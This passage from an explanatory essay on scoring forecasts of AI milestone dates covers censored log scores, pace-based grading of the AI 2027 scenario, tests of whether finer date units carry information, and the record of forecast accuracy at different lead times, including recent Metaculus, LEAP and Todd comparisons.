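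Density is also capped at about 35. On a 20-year range, a forecaster would reach that cap by spreading all their probability evenly over about seven months, so naming a week wouldn't raise their score further.

If a question's range ends in 2040 and the event hasn't happened by then, Metaculus scores each forecaster on the total probability they gave to dates after 2040. Someone who expected 2041 gets the same score as someone who expected 2090 if both gave the same total.

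Deadlines create another problem, because a question such as "will people land on the Moon again before 2030?" can settle early only as "yes". Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the life of a question. If that average stopped when the question settled, forecasters could raise their expected scores by starting near 100% and dropping later. Metaculus gives the example of Alex, who has a 20% chance of being fired this week and, failing that, a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. If the average covered only the time until Alex was fired, the honest forecast would have an expected score of +36, and saying 99% in the first week would have one of +68. Metaculus therefore counts the rest of the year as zeros if the question settles early, which changes the expected scores to +56 for the honest forecast and +48 for the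 inflated one.

### Events that have not happened yet

Most of the AI milestones that people argue about have not happened yet, but we can already start scoring forecasts of their dates. Medical statisticians face the same problem when a study ends while some patients are still alive. They know only that each survivor will die after the study ended, and they call such data right-censored.

For a forecast that someone reviews on date c, the censored log score is

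ln f(y) if the event happened on date y, before c

ln(1 − F(c)) if it has not happened by c

The second line is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to "not yet". Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, derive it from a general method. They group all dates after c into a single outcome in the forecast, because those dates can't be told apart at the review date, and then apply an ordinary proper score.

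If A and B's event keeps failing to happen, their scores go as follows:

| Still no event at the start of | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | −0.17 | −0.29 |
| 2028 | −1.84 | −0.46 |
| 2029 | −6.61 | −0.69 |

At the start of 2027, A is slightly ahead because A gave less probability to the earlier years. A year later, B is clearly ahead, although nobody yet knows when the event will happen.

Leaving out unsettled questions favors forecasters who predict early dates. For example, if 100 milestones each have a constant hazard of 10% a year, the average wait is ten years. After five years, about 39 of them have happened, with an average wait of only 2.3 years. Suppose one forecaster correctly gave every milestone an average wait of ten years, and another gave every milestone 2.3 years. On the 39 settled milestones, the first forecaster's average log score is −2.53 and the second's is −1.83, so the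 second appears better. With the other 61 included, the averages are −1.30 and −2.04, and the first forecaster scores better.

A badly designed censored score can bring the bias back. *Countdown Regression* (2018) proposed a version of CRPS for censored data and described it as proper, but Jonkers and colleagues cite later work showing that it need not be. With a fixed review date, if the event happens before that date, the 2018 score penalises a forecast more the further its late tail stretches past it. If the event has not happened by then, the length of the tail does not affect the score. Forecasters could therefore improve their expected scores by pulling their late tails in towards the review date, which would make their windows falsely narrow. Jonkers and colleagues avoid this by ignoring how a forecast spreads its probability after the review date, whether or not the event has happened.

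Their method also assumes that the timing of the review is unrelated to the timing of the event, except in ways the forecasters could already take into account. Reviewing old AI forecasts just after a dramatic release probably breaks this assumption. No score can test the part of a forecast beyond the review date, so a review in 2030 could test the nearer part of Halstead's and Lifland's August forecasts for the Automated Coder, but could not show whose long tail was better. If there were still no Automated Coder after April 2030, and nobody had deliberately slowed AI down, Kokotajlo's forecast would score −2.3, Halstead's about −1 and Lifland's about −0.7.

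### What has to be settled before a date can be scored

In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had described such a system as smarter than a Nobel laureate in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to make this forecast specific enough for a judge to mark right or wrong.

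The description did not state what such a system would have to do, so Greenblatt proposed that powerful AI should be able to automate AI research and development almost completely, along with most remote scientific work and the vast majority of remote white-collar jobs. He took "early 2027" to mean the first third of the year, or at most the first half. He would count the forecast as false if AI is obviously incapable of any of these things by the start of July 2027.

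Greenblatt also had to guess what probability Anthropic meant. Anthropic wrote "we expect" in its blog post, but in the document it sent to the government it wrote that such systems "could emerge" by then, and Amodei's original essay added that powerful AI might take much longer. Greenblatt settled on about 50% for Anthropic and gave his own probability as about 6%. If powerful AI doesn't arrive by then, Anthropic's forecast gets a Brier score of 0.25 and his gets 0.004. If it does, Anthropic's still gets 0.25 and his gets 0.88. But if "could" meant 25%, Anthropic's score would be 0.06 if powerful AI doesn't arrive and 0.56 if it does, so choosing between the two readings after the outcome is known could greatly improve Anthropic's score.

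A forecast can also be scored only if someone can observe the outcome. Anthropic did not promise to release powerful AI by early 2027, and a company could keep it for internal use. Greenblatt thinks strong evidence would come out quickly anyway, and that staff at AI companies could judge fairly easily whether AI research had been automated.

Waiting until mid-2027 to score the forecast doesn't help anyone planning now, so he worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to the milestones that should come before it. On that timeline, AI would make research engineers five times as productive by September 2026 and fully automate their work by that December. His own median forecast was a speed-up of about 1.75 times by the end of 2026.

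As of early December 2026, Anthropic's forecast is still open. It looks less far-fetched than when Greenblatt gave it 6%. In November, Lifland and colleagues reported an estimate by METR that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and calculated that AI is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Greenblatt had guessed that making engineers ten times as fast might make progress only about 1.7 times as fast. The two figures don't measure quite the same thing, but together they are evidence that actual progress is closer to the timeline he built for Anthropic than to his own.

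Full automation had not happened by late summer. In August, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's measured model research and development, up from under 1% in February, with people setting the tasks and supervising (Benaich, *State of AI Report 2026*, 2026). Lifland and colleagues expect an AI able to replace human researchers in 2027. If it comes in October, much of what Anthropic said will have been right, but the forecast will still have missed Greenblatt's deadline.

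Benaich's annual review ends with predictions for the next twelve months, and the State of AI Report (2026) says that each will have a named event, a threshold and a deadline. Eight of the nine in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) come reasonably close to this, such as the prediction that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on who is liable for purchases by AI agents. The ninth is harder to score because its full text is "AGI 2027", with no threshold for what counts as AGI.

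The forecast that AGI will arrive in 2027 has no definition of AGI, no probability and no test. Lee (2026), in the Korean-language article *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?"), judges that it can't be scored, because in a year some people will say that AGI is already here and others that it is far off, and neither group could prove the other wrong. Lee contrasts it with LEAP, a panel of experts and skilled forecasters, which defined AGI as AI that outperforms top-10% experts on 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

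Lee also offers a defence of leaving AGI undefined. Nobody agrees on what it is, and the date depends largely on how strict the definition is, so giving none could be the honest option. That may be a good reason not to forecast AGI at all, but it doesn't make a forecast that names a year any easier to check, and the prediction remains open with no definition.

A clearly worded forecast also needs a stated probability before anyone can check its calibration. The State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own past predictions, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, but without stated probabilities, nobody can tell whether a 48% hit rate is well calibrated. The report found that its misses had more to do with timing than direction. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become part of the US–China trade war within a year. It marked this as a miss in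 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of US export controls. A distribution over dates would have shown whether the forecast allowed for such a delay.

### Scoring a scenario by its pace

*AI 2027* is awkward to score because it is one detailed story, not a distribution. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the same authors, instead compares how fast each measurable quantity has moved with how fast it moved in the story, and expresses the result as a pace. A pace of 1 means reality is moving as fast as the story, and 0.5 means it is moving half as fast.

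In February 2026 they put the overall pace at about 65%. By August, according to Lifland and colleagues, it was roughly 70–90%, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. At 80%, an event due 20 months after the start of the story arrives five months late, and one due after 40 months arrives ten months late. Scoring only by months of error therefore favors predictions about the near future. Uncertainty about the pace also makes later dates more uncertain. A range of 70–90% puts the 20-month event between 22 and 29 months and the 40-month event between 44 and 57.

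The single figure depends on many choices. In February, AI Futures Project averaged by category to get 65%, but averaging the 15 individual predictions gave 75%, and taking their median gave 84%. The project averaged by category because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule, and it did not want them to dominate. METR's time horizons were at 104% of the pace of a central run of the project's 2025 model, but 66% of the pace on the graph it had originally published, which contained an error. The speed-up of AI research was behind schedule mostly because the project had lowered its estimate of the speed-up's starting value.

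A pace below 1 is also weaker evidence against the forecasters than it might seem. They had described the story as faster than about 80% of the futures they could imagine, so they should have expected reality to lag behind it. Pace measures the distance from the story but doesn't show whether the uncertainty around it was the right size. Checking that requires the percentiles each author published and one of the proper scores.

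The method is least reliable when people use it to predict. If the February pace continued, the story's takeoff, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved that range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By November, Lifland and colleagues had calculated that, if METR's estimate was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the story.

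## How can we test whether finer detail carries information?

We can see from scores that one forecaster beat another, but not whether the fine detail in the winner's forecasts helped. We can test this by removing some of the detail, which is called coarsening, and scoring the forecasts again. If a forecaster's months carry information, restating the forecasts in years should make the scores worse. If the months are guesswork, the scores should stay about the same or improve. The main evidence on coarsening comes from forecasts of probabilities, not dates.

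### Rounding off probabilities

US intelligence analysts usually express uncertainty in words. One defence of this habit is that a number would suggest precision that nobody has, since an analyst who says "7 in 10" instead of "6 in 10" is relying on gut feeling. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) tested this defence using data from the geopolitical tournament that Atanasov and colleagues also studied. The data included 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions.

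They first calculated the Brier score of the original forecasts. They then divided the scale from 0% to 100% into a few equal levels and rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its level. With three levels, which roughly match "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, every forecast above 67% becomes 83.3%. Finally, they scored the rounded forecasts and calculated the percentage by which the Brier score had worsened.

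Suppose a forecaster says 72%, and such events do happen 72% of the time. Rounding to 83.3% improves the score from 0.078 to 0.028 when the event happens and worsens it from 0.518 to 0.694 when it doesn't. The average goes from 0.202 to 0.214, about 6% worse. So rounding helps in most individual cases even though it loses information, and the loss shows up only over many questions.

Forecasts on the same question tend to be right or wrong together, so Friedman and colleagues counted each question as one observation. That cut their sample from 888,328 forecasts to 380 questions. The table shows how much the Brier score worsened on average.

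| Group | Original Brier score | Seven levels | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.189 | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained groups | 0.136 | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

Even untrained people working alone lost accuracy when their forecasts were rounded to three levels, so their finer distinctions carried some information. Superforecasters lost far more, but the 236% figure is a little misleading because it is an average of percentage changes. Superforecasters were often nearly certain and right, so their original scores were tiny. If someone gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, rounding to 16.7% makes their score about 70 times as large. On the median question, rounding to three levels made superforecasters' scores 55% worse.

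Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of levels to which forecasts could be rounded without a measurable loss of accuracy. For the average superforecaster it was 11.3, or steps of about nine percentage points. The true limit may be finer, because smaller losses can be detected in a larger sample, but the study is not evidence that a typical superforecaster can tell 63% from 64%.

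Once the researchers accounted for accuracy, effort and training, people who more often avoided multiples of ten could not reliably use any more levels than others. Education and numeracy made no clear difference either. An hour of training in probability helped, as did working in a team. The tournament's organisers had assigned people to both at random.

Rounding can also expose false precision. Across all forecasters, Friedman and colleagues found that rounding the most extreme forecasts (below about 14% or above about 86%) improved the log score by 7.5% on the median question. Many people had been too sure, and rounding moved their forecasts away from 0% and 100%.

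For AI dates, the biggest limitation is lead time. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed. The published study reports that its findings were generally consistent across lead times, but an earlier draft covering 288 of the questions, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2015), shows that the loss from rounding varied a lot. Rounding to three levels made scores 29.2% worse for forecasts made in the last 29 days, even after the researchers removed the easiest ones, and 6.2% worse for forecasts made 83 days ahead or more. Superforecasters' average loss fell from over 4,000% to 61%.

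Part of that drop occurs because scores are lower near the deadline, so the same absolute loss is a larger percentage. But with seven equal levels, the average loss at the longer lead times was only 1.2%, too small to distinguish from zero, though superforecasters still lost about 10%. Detail therefore seems to be worth less further ahead, which here means a few months.

Rounding finished forecasts cannot reveal whether thinking through details made them worse, because rounding wouldn't undo that harm. In experiments on sports predictions, *Making Detailed Predictions Makes (Some) Predictions Worse* found that people who first predicted details of a game sometimes became worse at predicting the winner, apparently because the details distracted them from more useful information. Someone who writes a month-by-month story before choosing a median could have the same problem, though the experiments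 did not test that.

### Adding noise instead of rounding

The pseudonymous blogger niplav (2023), in *Precision of Sets of Forecasts*, objects to rounding as a measure of precision. Rounding can improve a forecast by luck, as in the 72% example, so with few forecasts the score moves up and down as the rounding gets coarser. Very strong rounding turns every forecast into 50%, which improves the score of anyone who did worse than chance. Rounding in equal steps of probability also treats the gap between 96% and 99.99999% like the gap between 51% and 55%, although the first is a far larger increase in confidence.

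To deal with the last problem, niplav works in log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)). On this scale 50% is 0, 90% is 2.2 and 99% is 4.6, so the same change in probability is a larger step near certainty. niplav adds random noise to each forecast's log-odds instead of rounding, converts the result back into a probability and takes the log score. niplav repeats this with new draws, averages the scores, and widens the noise until the average has fallen by 0.01. The width at that point is the measure of precision, and a smaller width is supposed to mean more precise forecasts.

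| Source of forecasts | Noise width |
|---|---|
| Metaculus | 1.19 |
| The geopolitical tournament's prediction markets | 1.28 |
| PredictionBook, a site where people record predictions | 1.32 |
| The geopolitical tournament's individual forecasts | 1.50 |

A width of 1.19 means that a forecast of 50% could move between about 36% and 64%, and one of 90% between about 83% and 94%. This wide range depends on the 0.01 threshold, which niplav admits is probably arbitrary. The method is also slow, and it gave unstable answers on small sets of forecasts. Readers who replied to *Precision of Sets of Forecasts* pointed out that the result depends on the choice of scoring rule. One proved niplav's conjecture that more noise always lowers the expected log score, and noted that this is not true of the Brier score.

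A more serious flaw in the method is that random noise added to a forecast's log-odds, if it averages zero, lowers the expected log score by the same amount whether or not the event happens. The log score is ln p for "yes" and ln(1−p) for "no", and the difference between the two is the log-odds. The noise leaves this difference unchanged on average, so it must lower both scores equally. For an 80% forecast, noise with a width of 1.2 lowers either score by about 0.01 on average.

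The measure depends only on the forecasts, so it would give the same result if every outcome in the data were reversed. It therefore can't show whether anyone's detail was informative. The penalty for noise is largest near 50% and smallest near certainty, so Metaculus's lower number means that its forecasts were, in effect, closer to 50%.

Whether rounding improves a forecast's score depends on what happened. The test relies on this, but it also means that rounding can improve the score by luck in a small sample. Over hundreds of questions, the lucky improvements should cancel out, so if rounding still improves the score, the extra detail was probably making the forecasts less accurate.

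One reader gave an example where no test of this kind works. Alice and Bob each say there is a 32.69230769% chance that a marble drawn from an urn will be red. Alice watched someone fill the urn with 52 marbles, 17 of them red, and Bob made the number up. They get the same score on a single draw, so we could tell them apart only by comparing their forecasts on many different urns or by asking how they got the number.

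### The same test for dates

Friedman and colleagues suggested that their method could be extended to other quantities, such as how much a policy might cost. It extends fairly easily to dates if the forecaster gives a full distribution. We can coarsen a monthly forecast into years by adding up the probability in each year and spreading it evenly over the twelve months. This preserves the probability of each year but removes any claim about which part of the year is more likely.

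For a calibrated bell curve, there is a simple formula for the expected damage. If s is the standard deviation and w is the width of the new unit, or bin, then as long as w is small compared with s,

average loss in log score ≈ w² / (24s²)

The loss is in nats, the units of a natural logarithm. A loss of 0.01 nats means that a typical forecast gives about 1% less probability to the date that turns out to be right.

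The formula comes from the slope of the original curve within each bin, where the coarse version is flat. At a distance u from the middle of the bin, the two differ by a fraction of about gu, where g is the slope of the curve divided by its height. The average loss is half the average of (gu)². Across a bin of width w, the average of u² is w²/12. For a bell curve, the average of g² is 1/s². Multiplying these two averages and halving the result gives the formula.

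If a forecast has a standard deviation of 24 months, its 80% window is about five years wide. Stating it in yearly bins loses 12²/(24 × 24²), or 0.0104 nats of information, and monthly bins lose almost nothing. So giving months instead of years gains about 0.01 nats, even if the forecaster is perfectly calibrated and gives every month the correct probability. The gain is small because the probability changes little from one month to the next.

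With a standard deviation of 2 months, the window is about five months wide and the month matters much more. Using monthly instead of quarterly bins gains about 0.08 nats. (A quarter isn't small compared with two months, so the formula is slightly off here, but an exact calculation also rounds to 0.08.)

The value of a finer unit therefore depends on how wide the forecast is. Because the ratio is squared, halving the forecast's standard deviation makes the same finer unit four times as valuable.

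### How many forecasts the test needs

Coarsening a single forecast can help or hurt, depending on which end of the bin the event lands in. If the average loss from coarsening is L, the variance of the loss is about 2L, so the average over n independent forecasts has a standard error of about √(2L/n). L is therefore two standard errors from zero when n is about 8/L.

| Standard deviation of forecast | Change of unit | Gain in nats | Settled forecasts needed |
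|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | decades to years | 0.04 | about 200 |
| 24 months | years to months | 0.01 | about 770 |
| 24 months | quarters to months | 0.0006 | about 14,000 |
| 2 months | quarters to months | 0.08 | about 100 |

These numbers are optimistic. If the expected loss is exactly two standard errors, the measured loss will fall below that threshold half the time by chance. For an 80% chance of detecting the gain from using months instead of years, the test would need about 1,550 forecasts instead of 770.

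It can also take many questions to tell which of two forecasters is better. *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation by a Metaculus employee, compared a perfect forecaster with one whose probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average. The worse forecaster won about 24% of 50-question tournaments. Even with 100 questions, a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time.

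AGI will arrive at most once, so nobody can run the coarsening test directly on AGI dates. Collecting forecasts from 770 people, or 770 updates from one person, wouldn't help, because a single arrival date would settle all of them.

The test can also miss overconfidence. Suppose the forecaster states a standard deviation of s, but the actual errors have a standard deviation of t. The loss from coarsening is then the formula's result times (2 − t²/s²), which stays positive until t is about 1.4 times s. A forecaster who states a standard deviation of 24 months, but whose errors have one of 30, would still seem to benefit from naming months, because events would still fall more often where the forecast curve is higher.

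The width of a forecaster's windows is much easier to check than the value of finer units. If the real errors are one and a half times as large as stated, 80% windows will catch only about 61% of outcomes, a shortfall that reaches two standard errors after about 17 independent forecasts. The width also matters more. Making windows this much too narrow lowers the expected log score by about 0.22 nats per forecast, roughly 20 times what a forecaster with a standard deviation of 24 months gains by naming months instead of years. For most AI forecasts, it will be more useful to ask whether the window is too narrow than whether the unit is too fine.

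### Using short-range forecasts as a stand-in

Someone who forecasts AGI can also forecast nearer milestones, such as when an AI will first pass a given METR time horizon or when a company's revenue will reach some level. Suppose they publish full distributions for ten such milestones every quarter, with standard deviations of about two months. After two and a half years they would have made 100 forecasts. Once those resolved, there would be just enough data to test whether their forecasts are more accurate when stated to the month than when rounded to the quarter. They could start checking whether their distributions are too wide or too narrow after the first few quarters.

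We would learn something from this about how the same person handles evidence, but applying it to AGI takes some large assumptions. One is that the milestones are independent, when in fact AI milestones tend to come early or late together because they depend on the same chips, companies and research. If the hits and misses of different windows have an average correlation of 0.1, then 100 milestones give only about as much information as nine independent ones, and adding more milestones could never raise that above ten. Spreading the forecasts over several years would help if the things that speed up or delay AI change in that time.

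Another assumption is that six-month forecasts and AGI forecasts go wrong for similar reasons. Over six months, a forecaster can mostly extend a trend and allow for product schedules. An AGI forecast also has to allow for obstacles that nobody has met yet, and for the possibility that the trend stops. A good record on six-month forecasts is some evidence of general care and calibration, but it hardly tests a forecaster's ability to predict AGI.

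The stand-in also assumes that skill carries over to longer lead times. The draft results of *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting* cast doubt on this, because the value of fine distinctions shrank within a single year. A more cautious assumption is that errors grow in proportion to lead time. A forecaster whose errors have a standard deviation of 2 months for events six months away would then have one of 24 months for events six years away. A month is half of the first and a year is half of the second, so by the formula both units are equally informative. A record that justifies naming the month of an event six months away would then justify naming the year of one six years away.

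## How accurate are forecasts at different lead times?

We need many old forecasts to check whether errors grow in proportion to lead time, but there are few with lead times beyond a year or so. Most public forecasting happens in competitions and betting markets, where people want results quickly. The best evidence comes from two websites for hobbyists, a few academic studies, and recent forecasts about AI.

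### Why long-range forecasts can look more accurate

Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, collected 47,548 forecasts that 1,846 people had made on PredictionBook and sorted them by lead time. For each lead-time group, he calculated the average Brier score and the average Brier score the same forecasts would have earned if events had happened exactly as often as people said they would.

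| Lead time | Forecasts | Brier score | Score if perfectly calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 36,248 | 0.162 | 0.138 |
| 1–3 years | 7,081 | 0.162 | 0.139 |
| 3–5 years | 2,850 | 0.149 | 0.126 |
| Over 5 years | 1,369 | 0.140 | 0.118 |

Lower scores are better, so people seem to have done best on the most distant events, as niplav had earlier found on the same site. The long-range questions were probably easier. The score in the last column depends only on how close the forecasts were to 0% or 100%. It fell by 0.020 between the shortest and longest lead times, while the actual score fell by 0.022. So nearly all the improvement came from people giving more extreme probabilities to distant events, without becoming any more overconfident.

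Forecasts can look more accurate at longer lead times if more of them are on easy questions, an example of Simpson's paradox. Suppose a site has hard questions, such as whether a bill will pass, and easy ones, such as whether a stable country will still exist. On hard questions, the average Brier score is 0.20 a month ahead and 0.24 five years ahead. On easy questions, it is 0.04 a month ahead and 0.08 five years ahead. Accuracy falls with lead time on both kinds. But if 80% of the month-ahead forecasts and only 20% of the five-year forecasts are on hard questions, the overall average improves from 0.168 a month ahead to 0.112 five years ahead.

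Comparing early and late forecasts on the same question avoids mistaking differences between questions for an effect of lead time. niplav made this comparison and found that later forecasts were generally more accurate on both PredictionBook and Metaculus, at least after excluding PredictionBook questions with fewer than ten forecasts. Across 798 settled yes-or-no questions on Metaculus, Dillon found an average score of 0.151 at lead times under a year and about 0.17 at longer ones.

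A forecaster with excellent scores on five-year forecasts may have been answering questions where "no" was nearly certain. Such a record is little evidence of how well they can predict something like the arrival date of the Automated Coder.

Dillon found that people on both sites overestimated how often things would happen, and that this error grew with lead time. He fitted a simple correction to half of the PredictionBook data, using people who had made at least 25 forecasts. It lowers a 70% forecast to 64% at lead times under a year, and to 49% at lead times over five years. He regards the correction as only a rough guide, but the direction of the error is fairly clear. Most of the questions were about whether some event would happen, so the forecasters were expecting change too soon. They may have neglected base rates, since it feels odd to give 5% to something plausible that has years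 to happen.

### Forecasts ten or more years ahead

In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser of the foundation Open Philanthropy tried to find out how accurate forecasts are at lead times of at least ten years, but he learned very little from past forecasting exercises. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge. A 1964 forecast said that "reliable" weather forecasts would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate they had to be to count as reliable. Others were clear, such as a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000, but they rarely came with a probability. There was also usually no simple method to compare the forecasts with, so Muehlhauser couldn't tell whether accurate ones reflected skill or easy questions.

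Muehlhauser did find some evidence at shorter lead times. In the geopolitical tournament that Atanasov and colleagues studied, the organisers measured how well people distinguished events that would happen from events that wouldn't. About 375 days before a question closed, ordinary forecasters did about as well as chance. Superforecasters did much better than chance, and were about as accurate at 375 days as at 125. Muehlhauser thought this was at least compatible with their accuracy falling fairly slowly over longer periods.

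*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) scored forecasts with much longer lead times. In 1988 and 1997, Philip Tetlock asked a total of 47 people, many of them specialists, how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also forecast whether certain borders would change, and by 2022 the outcomes of all the forecasts were known.

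The researchers compared the forecasters with a base-rate method that gave every country the same probability, equal to how often such changes actually happened. Nobody could have known those frequencies in advance, so the method was hard to beat. The table gives average Brier scores.

| Lead time | Nuclear: base rate | Nuclear: non-experts | Nuclear: experts | Borders: base rate | Borders: all forecasters |
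|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| 10 years | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| 25 years | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

Every group's score got worse with lead time, but so did the base-rate method's, because more countries change over 25 years than over 5. A fairer measure is how far the forecasters beat the base rate. On borders, their scores (lower is better) were about a third lower than the base rate's at 5 and 10 years, but only 12% lower at 25 years. On nuclear weapons, the experts' score was still half the base rate's at 25 years.

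The topic seems to matter at least as much as the lead time. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, a follow-up to the study, reports the chance that a forecaster would rate a change that happened as more likely than one that didn't. It was 97% for specialists forecasting nuclear weapons 25 years ahead, but 86% for forecasts of borders only five years ahead.

One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did so in 2006, nine years after the forecast. The forecaster had good reasons for giving a window only five years wide, because building a nuclear bomb takes years of effort and specialists knew which countries were trying.

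These results are weak evidence about AI forecasts, because AI does not change slowly and Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that do. They wanted to give long-range forecasting a fair chance, and they say that they biased the test in its favour. In addition, only three countries changed nuclear status, and only 15 of the forecasters counted as experts on the subject.

The study also found a habit that could distort forecasts of dates. Suppose someone gives an event a 20% chance within five years and thinks the risk will stay constant. They should then give it 67% within 25 years. Forecasters who started at 10% or more mostly gave less than this calculation implies, as if their first answer had held the later ones down. If our forecaster says 50% for 25 years instead of 67%, their median date moves from under 16 years away to 25. (The risk might really fall over time, in which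 case the lower answer would be right.)

### Too late, or too narrow?

A forecaster with large errors can still be useful if their windows are wide enough to allow for them, but the windows are often too narrow. This habit is called overprecision, and psychologists have found it repeatedly. In an experiment published by Alpert and Raiffa in 1982, students gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answers to factual questions, and about four in ten of the answers fell outside. Professionals also do badly. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) studied more than 13,300 forecasts of stock market returns by financial executives, whose 80% windows caught the actual return only 36% of the time.

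People who made more forecasts on PredictionBook were less overconfident, perhaps because practice helps or because overconfident people give up early. When people who had made fewer than five forecasts gave an event an 80–90% chance, it happened only 50–60% of the time. Dillon calculated how far each group's forecasts should have moved towards 50% to get the best possible Brier score. It was 48% of the way for people who had made one forecast and under 6% for people who had made more than 100.

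An 80% window can also miss too often because of bias, meaning that its centre is consistently too early or too late. Suppose two forecasters both draw bell curves with a standard deviation of 3 years. The first has no bias, but the actual errors have a standard deviation of 4.5 years. The second has the width right, but events come 3 years earlier on average than forecast. Both forecasters' 80% windows catch about 60% of outcomes, so distinguishing the two problems requires checking which side of the window the misses fall on. For the first forecaster, about 20% of events come too early for the window and 20% too late. For the second, 39% come too early and 1% too late.

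The cure is different in each case. The first forecaster should widen the windows, and the second should move them earlier.

This test is less reliable for AI milestones, because they tend to come early or late together. If AI progress speeds up, an unbiased forecaster whose windows were too narrow to allow for a change of pace will also have all their misses on one side. Distinguishing bias from windows that are too narrow requires forecasts from several periods, some with faster progress than expected and some with slower.

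### AI forecasts up to two years ahead

Metaculus analyzed its own record on AI, covering 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions about quantities or dates. It scored two combined forecasts. The Community Prediction is a median of users' forecasts that gives more weight to recent ones. The Metaculus Prediction gives more weight to users with good records and then makes the result more extreme. Metaculus expressed the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) as a fraction of each question's range.

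| | Brier score, yes-or-no questions | CRPS, quantities and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Know-nothing forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |

On a date question with a range of 20 years, a CRPS of 0.096 would be 1.9 years, compared with 3.4 years for a forecast that spread its probability evenly. Critics had called the yes-or-no results close to chance. Metaculus replied with a simulation in which a perfectly calibrated Community Prediction still scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. That seems a fair defence, since some questions really are close to 50-50. But the questions ranged from chip exports to the popularity of research fields, and Metaculus warned that doing well on them doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular AI question.

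The community's forecasts may also have been too precise. One of the analysts reported that the community was overconfident on the quantity and date questions where it scored worst. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nearly any forecaster will look overconfident on their worst questions. The Metaculus Prediction, which is more extreme than the community's forecast, provides better evidence. It did better than the community on yes-or-no questions but slightly worse on quantities and dates, perhaps because the community's ranges were already narrow enough.

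Newer forecasts have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question asked for the longest METR time horizon at 80% success that any AI would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours on this measure, which is stricter than the 50% horizon. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

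On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. This was already above the public's median forecast and 18 minutes below the experts', with almost eight months of the year left.

The experts' answers also fit together rather badly. Going from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year means doubling about every seven months, a pace that would bring the 80% horizon to eight hours around September 2027. But when LEAP asked when it would reach eight hours, the experts' median was 2030, compared with 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Some experts may have had reasons to expect a slowdown, and medians of different questions don't have to agree exactly. But people seem to have followed the trend for a few months and then relied on a vaguer sense of how long things take.

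In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd compared several groups' forecasts with about 18 months of progress. Todd writes about AI and has been on the LEAP panel since August 2025.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
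| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of the largest AI company | *AI 2027*: $38 billion in September 2026 | About $65 billion |

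(The revenue figures are annual rates, not totals for a calendar year.) AI progress beat the forecast in every row, even though Todd's forecasts for the two tests were higher than most people's and *AI 2027* was an unusually fast scenario. Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less, though superforecasters were slightly closer than experts on the METR question. Leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated progress. Todd suggests that when they said something would happen in six months, one should have expected it in 6 to 18 months.

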